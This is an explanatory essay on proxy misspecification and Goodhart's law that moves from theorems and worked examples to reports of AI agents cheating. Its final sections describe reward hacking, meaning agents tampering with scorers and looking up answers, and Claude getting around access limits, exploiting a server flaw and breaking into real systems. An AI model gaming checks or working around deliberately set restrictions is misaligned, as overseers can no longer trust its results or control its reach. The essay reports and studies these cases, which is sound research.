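A machine receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. It then changes the world until the proxy cannot increase any further.

The theorem assumes that for every value u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. Under that assumption, for every incomplete proxy of the kind described and any u, however low, the machine will end up in a state worth u or less if an attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough lower limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the compactness assumption fails, the result fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

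The main proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among the possible states worth at least u. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. From there, the machine can give up a little of an attribute missing from the proxy and use what it saves to raise one that the proxy includes. If the floor allows this, the new state is possible and scores higher than any state worth at least u. A machine that keeps raising its score must eventually exceed the highest score among those states, and every state it reaches beyond that score is worth less than u.

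In the bottle factory, the attributes are bottles and cash. The theorem requires the owner to prefer more bottles to fewer, other things being equal, so suppose each unsold bottle is worth 1p as scrap glass. Each bottle costs 20p to make, so an unsold one loses 19p. An owner with £20,000 to spend and no credit ends up with 100,000 unsold bottles and a loss of £19,000. If a bank lends the factory another £1 million, the machine makes 5 million more bottles and loses a further £950,000. The loss stops growing only when the owner's cash and credit run out.

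Harm stays small when one of the assumptions fails. The owner without credit cannot lose much because the floor is too high. If customers would buy any number of bottles at 30p, the compactness assumption would fail, because the owner would keep getting richer as the machine raised output without limit, even though the score still left out the cost. The theorem also assumes that the machine always reaches the highest possible score.

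### Where to stop

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

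Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and that the machine treats revenue and engagement alike and diversity and well-being alike.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the incomplete proxy first takes the site to the best possible state. Optimising it further loses everything gained, and the last 1 per cent of the proxy lowers value by almost 2 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the example meets the theorem's conditions, and the value does end below where it started. But it can't fall without limit, because the machine gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero, so the assumption of a low floor is missing.

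One of the two remedies they analyse is to forbid the machine from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But from this starting point the machine could do nothing useful, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units.

The other option is to let people revise the proxy as the machine works. The proxy should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value gained for each unit of the limited resource. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two about 0.07, so the designers chose the right pair. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and it is time to stop. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If it might waste resources, the best guaranteed result is no gain,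 which people get by switching it off at once.

Combining the remedies gives the best result. If the machine is allowed to trade only revenue against diversity, it moves both to 5 and raises the value to 18. If it is then allowed to trade only engagement against well-being, the value reaches 20. But somebody has to judge how much each attribute matters at each stage, including well-being, which the designers left out because they couldn't measure it. Making these judgments may still be easier than writing a complete formula, since people often notice that a community has become unpleasant without being able to define a pleasant one.

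### Goodhart's law beyond banking

A measure can become a target and still be a good measure. A thermostat targets an oven's temperature, for example, and that temperature is still a good measure of how hot the oven is. The most quoted version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is therefore too strong if taken literally. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in 1997 about the rating of British universities.

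David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated several mechanisms in "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" (2018):

- *Regressional*: whoever picks the highest score also picks good luck, so the winner is usually less good than its score.
- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails at the extremes, as it does when the factory makes more than 100,000 bottles.
- *Causal*: pushing the measure doesn't move the thing it stood for. A match held under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room.
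- *Adversarial*: other people have aims of their own and adjust to the measure, as the banks did.

The regressional kind can be mild or severe, depending on how the errors are distributed. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang proved a version of this in "On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment" (2024). Suppose candidates' true scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Instrument A adds an error drawn from the same bell curve to every reading. Instrument B is exactly right 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise gives a random number between −100 and 100.

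| Reading | Expected true score with A | Expected true score with B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.01 |

Instrument B is far better than A for ordinary readings. But a true score of 6 is so rare that a reading of 6 from B is almost certainly wrong, whereas a higher reading from A always means a better candidate on average. Somebody who checked both instruments on a few hundred typical candidates would choose B, even though A is better for finding the single best candidate in a million.

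El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless and strong when doing so is harmful. The bottle factory is an example of the strong law, and Instrument B is an example of the weak law because the person with its highest reading is only average.

One defence is to optimise less strongly. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the top one. With instrument B and a million candidates, a random choice from the top 1 per cent of readings has an expected true score of about 2.6, compared with about 0 for the candidate with the highest reading. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this proposal with other work on limiting how strongly a system optimises a goal that may be wrong.

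Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022). They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. When they did this by picking the best of many answers, the true score followed the curve

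d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the imitation. The score rises until d = α/(2β) and then declines gradually. Larger imitations reached higher peaks. The harm was mild near the peak, so an engineer who stopped a little too late would have lost little. But finding the peak required the true score, which in practice means asking people.

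### Working out the goal from behaviour

If people are bad at writing goals down, perhaps a machine could infer their goals from what they do. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of this problem for control engineering in "When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?" (1964). He started with a controller and asked which cost functions, if any, would make it the best one, whereas engineers usually start with a cost function and look for the best controller. Kalman's problem is now called inverse optimal control.

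The heated room gives a small example. Its controller adds k watts for each degree of error. Let e be the error and u the extra heat, beyond what holds the room at its setpoint in steady weather. The controller minimises

J = ∫ (q·e² + u²) dt

when q = k² + 200k, where 200 is twice the room's heat loss per degree. With k = 900, q is 990,000. An observer could conclude that the owner dislikes one degree of error about as much as 995 watts of extra heating.

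The trouble is that almost any controller passes. If k is 10, the room barely responds to cold, yet the controller is optimal for an owner with q = 2,100, who hardly minds being cold. Kalman's test does exclude some controllers. One that turned the heating down by 50 watts for each degree of cold would still settle, because the walls steady the room, but q would be −7,500. No owner who dislikes errors could have chosen it. For plants with one input, Kalman showed that an optimal controller never enlarges disturbances at any frequency. (Bode's trade-off doesn't forbid this, because the response of such loops dies away too slowly at high frequencies for his formula to apply.)

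Even when a controller passes, its cost function isn't unique. Doubling the whole cost function leaves the optimal controller unchanged. The same 900 watts per degree is also optimal for an owner who discounts the future by 0.1 per cent a second and has q = 1,080,000. The two owners have different goals, but nobody could tell them apart by watching this heater.

In "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took up the same problem for agents that learn from rewards. The task is to find a reward for which somebody's observed behaviour is best, given a model of the surroundings. A reward of zero everywhere always works, because it makes every action equally good. Less trivial rewards can also fit the same behaviour, as with two of the traffic rewards, for low waiting time and for a fall in waiting time, which have the same best controller. To choose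 among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. That is a reasonable guess, but the behaviour doesn't support it over other guesses.

More varied evidence narrows down the possible goals. Powers's test for the controlled variable works by disturbing things. Similarly, an observer who saw the owner's heating before and after the price of fuel doubled would learn more than one who saw a year of steady prices. Mistakes are harder to deal with. Someone who leaves a window open in January with the heating on may want fresh air or may have forgotten to close it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that observation can't separate people's wishes from their errors without some assumption about how people go wrong, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't supply that assumption. For example,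 a person who always picks the best action for some goal behaves exactly like someone with the opposite goal who always picks the worst.

A machine could ask people to compare outcomes instead. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that this doesn't help if the machine turns the answers into a single ranking, because people's comparisons can conflict. Eckersley's examples are mostly about the welfare of populations, but three signal timings are enough to show how it happens:

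| Timing | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| B | 18 seconds | 100 seconds |
| C | 16 seconds | 140 seconds |

Suppose people judge by the average wait unless the longest waits differ by more than a minute. They prefer B to A and C to B, but A to C. No score can match all three preferences, since C would have to score both higher and lower than A.

Eckersley suggests letting the machine treat some comparisons as uncertain, and proves that at least two comparisons in any such circle must be uncertain. If only the comparison between A and C were uncertain, the other two would settle it in favour of C. The machine then needs a rule for what to do when it is uncertain, such as asking a person or doing nothing. Eckersley concedes that none of the options is ideal.

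### Purpose as what a system does

Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management, said in a 2001 lecture that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. An investigator who starts from results is less likely to be misled by mission statements.

A problem with the maxim is that it makes every failure a purpose. By this standard, the bottle factory's purpose would be to ruin its owner. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in 2025 that a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would likewise have the purpose of curing two-thirds of them.

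Defining a system's purpose as whatever it does would also make mistakes impossible to describe. If the purpose of the A320's braking logic was whatever it did at Warsaw, then the logic worked perfectly there, and the investigators had no reason to recommend changes.

Beer's maxim doesn't distinguish a system's goal from its side effects. A weaker version, based on Powers's test, is more useful because it does. If a worker slows one production line, the factory's controller speeds up the others, so the controller is acting to keep output high. If someone removes half the unsold bottles, the controller does nothing differently, so the pile of unsold bottles is a side effect.

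The maxim does have some force against people who know about a side effect and could stop it. Engineers in the Twin Cities knew about the long waits at ramp meters and kept the strategy that caused them. They never aimed to make drivers wait, but it seems fair to say that their working goal gave those waits little weight, whatever they officially said about serving drivers.

### AI agents that cheat

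People state an AI system's goal in several forms. A numerical reward shapes the model's behavior during training, the user's instruction then describes the task in words, and a program may check the result. Each of these can differ from what people want and from the others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

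The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20 models. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8, so the order of models with similar rates means little.

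The count includes different kinds of failure. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to free up space in a shared cache, and the agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using. According to Faisal, the instruction was incomplete, though most people would have understood from "shared" that they should check first. In another kind of failure, the user's instruction is clear enough, but the agent tampers with the program that scores its work, satisfying the check instead of the instruction.

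All the models faced the same scenarios, so the wording of the instructions can't explain why some cheated so much more than others. The wording might still explain part of the cheating, because a model that interprets instructions well can follow their intent even when they are poorly written.

One experiment tested this more directly by changing only the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from the testing equipment. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

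About three-quarters of the cheating therefore went away when the goal was stated more fully, which suggests that much of it came from a misstated goal. A model that isn't told otherwise might reasonably treat a web search as part of solving a security puzzle. The warning may also have worked as a threat, so clearer wording may not explain the whole drop. The remaining 8.5 per cent is hard to explain by unclear wording. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under the strictest instructions than with none. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the testing equipment.

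Removing a shortcut can work better than forbidding it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts reduced exploits from about 6.5 per cent of runs to 0.8, a relative reduction of 87.7 per cent, and the models completed as many tasks as before. In 72 per cent of the exploits, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

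When a model ignores an instruction, the cause may be a goal that was misstated in training. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers must design training tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. If a training task rewards passing a test and the easiest way to pass is to alter the test, the model learns to alter tests. Even if a user later states the goal well by asking for honest work, the model has already been trained on a goal that someone else stated badly. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

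### Restrictions as obstacles

Cheating also happens outside tests designed to catch it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its model Claude took on real systems. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

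Most of the unintended behaviors Anthropic reported from its evaluations of Claude were examples of what it calls persistence, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thought some failures might not have happened if the tasks had specified the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. It added that users give models ambiguous tasks every day, so clear wording can't be the only safeguard.

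Anthropic withheld some details to protect the organisations involved, so the cases are hard to classify with confidence. The form looks most like a misstated goal, since an instruction to complete a form may or may not include sending it. The link shorteners look more like a goal that was stated but not followed. Somebody had set the browsing tool's limits on purpose, and a model that needs a trick to get past a limit has good evidence that the limit exists. The fee involves the goal of the website's owner, who had stated it plainly, though the user's task may not have mentioned it.

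Four more serious incidents fit neither description. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Attacking every system in reach may be a suitable goal inside a simulation. An assumption about the environment was wrong, as at Warsaw, where the engineers' conditions were sensible for an aircraft whose wheels grip the runway. The models might have noticed that the systems were real, just as a pilot might notice that the brakes aren't working, but better wording of the goal would not have fixed the configuration error.

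Microsoft has tried to decide in advance what its models should do when finishing a task conflicts with respecting a limit. It published a draft code of conduct for them on 14 September 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026) and asked for comments (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). The magazine THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

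This ranked list suits the problem better than a weight would, because a model that weighed control against success could justify getting around a limit whenever the task seemed important enough. Several of Claude's actions would clearly be violations under the draft, while an ordinary task description left that open to dispute.

However, the code can't make a model comply. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so it provides no evidence about behaviour. In Kouremetis's experiment, models still cheated a good deal under the strictest instructions. Strict ranking could also lead a model that took the code literally to abandon an urgent repair because of a limit somebody had set by mistake. In that case it should probably stop and ask, which takes little time if somebody is there to answer.
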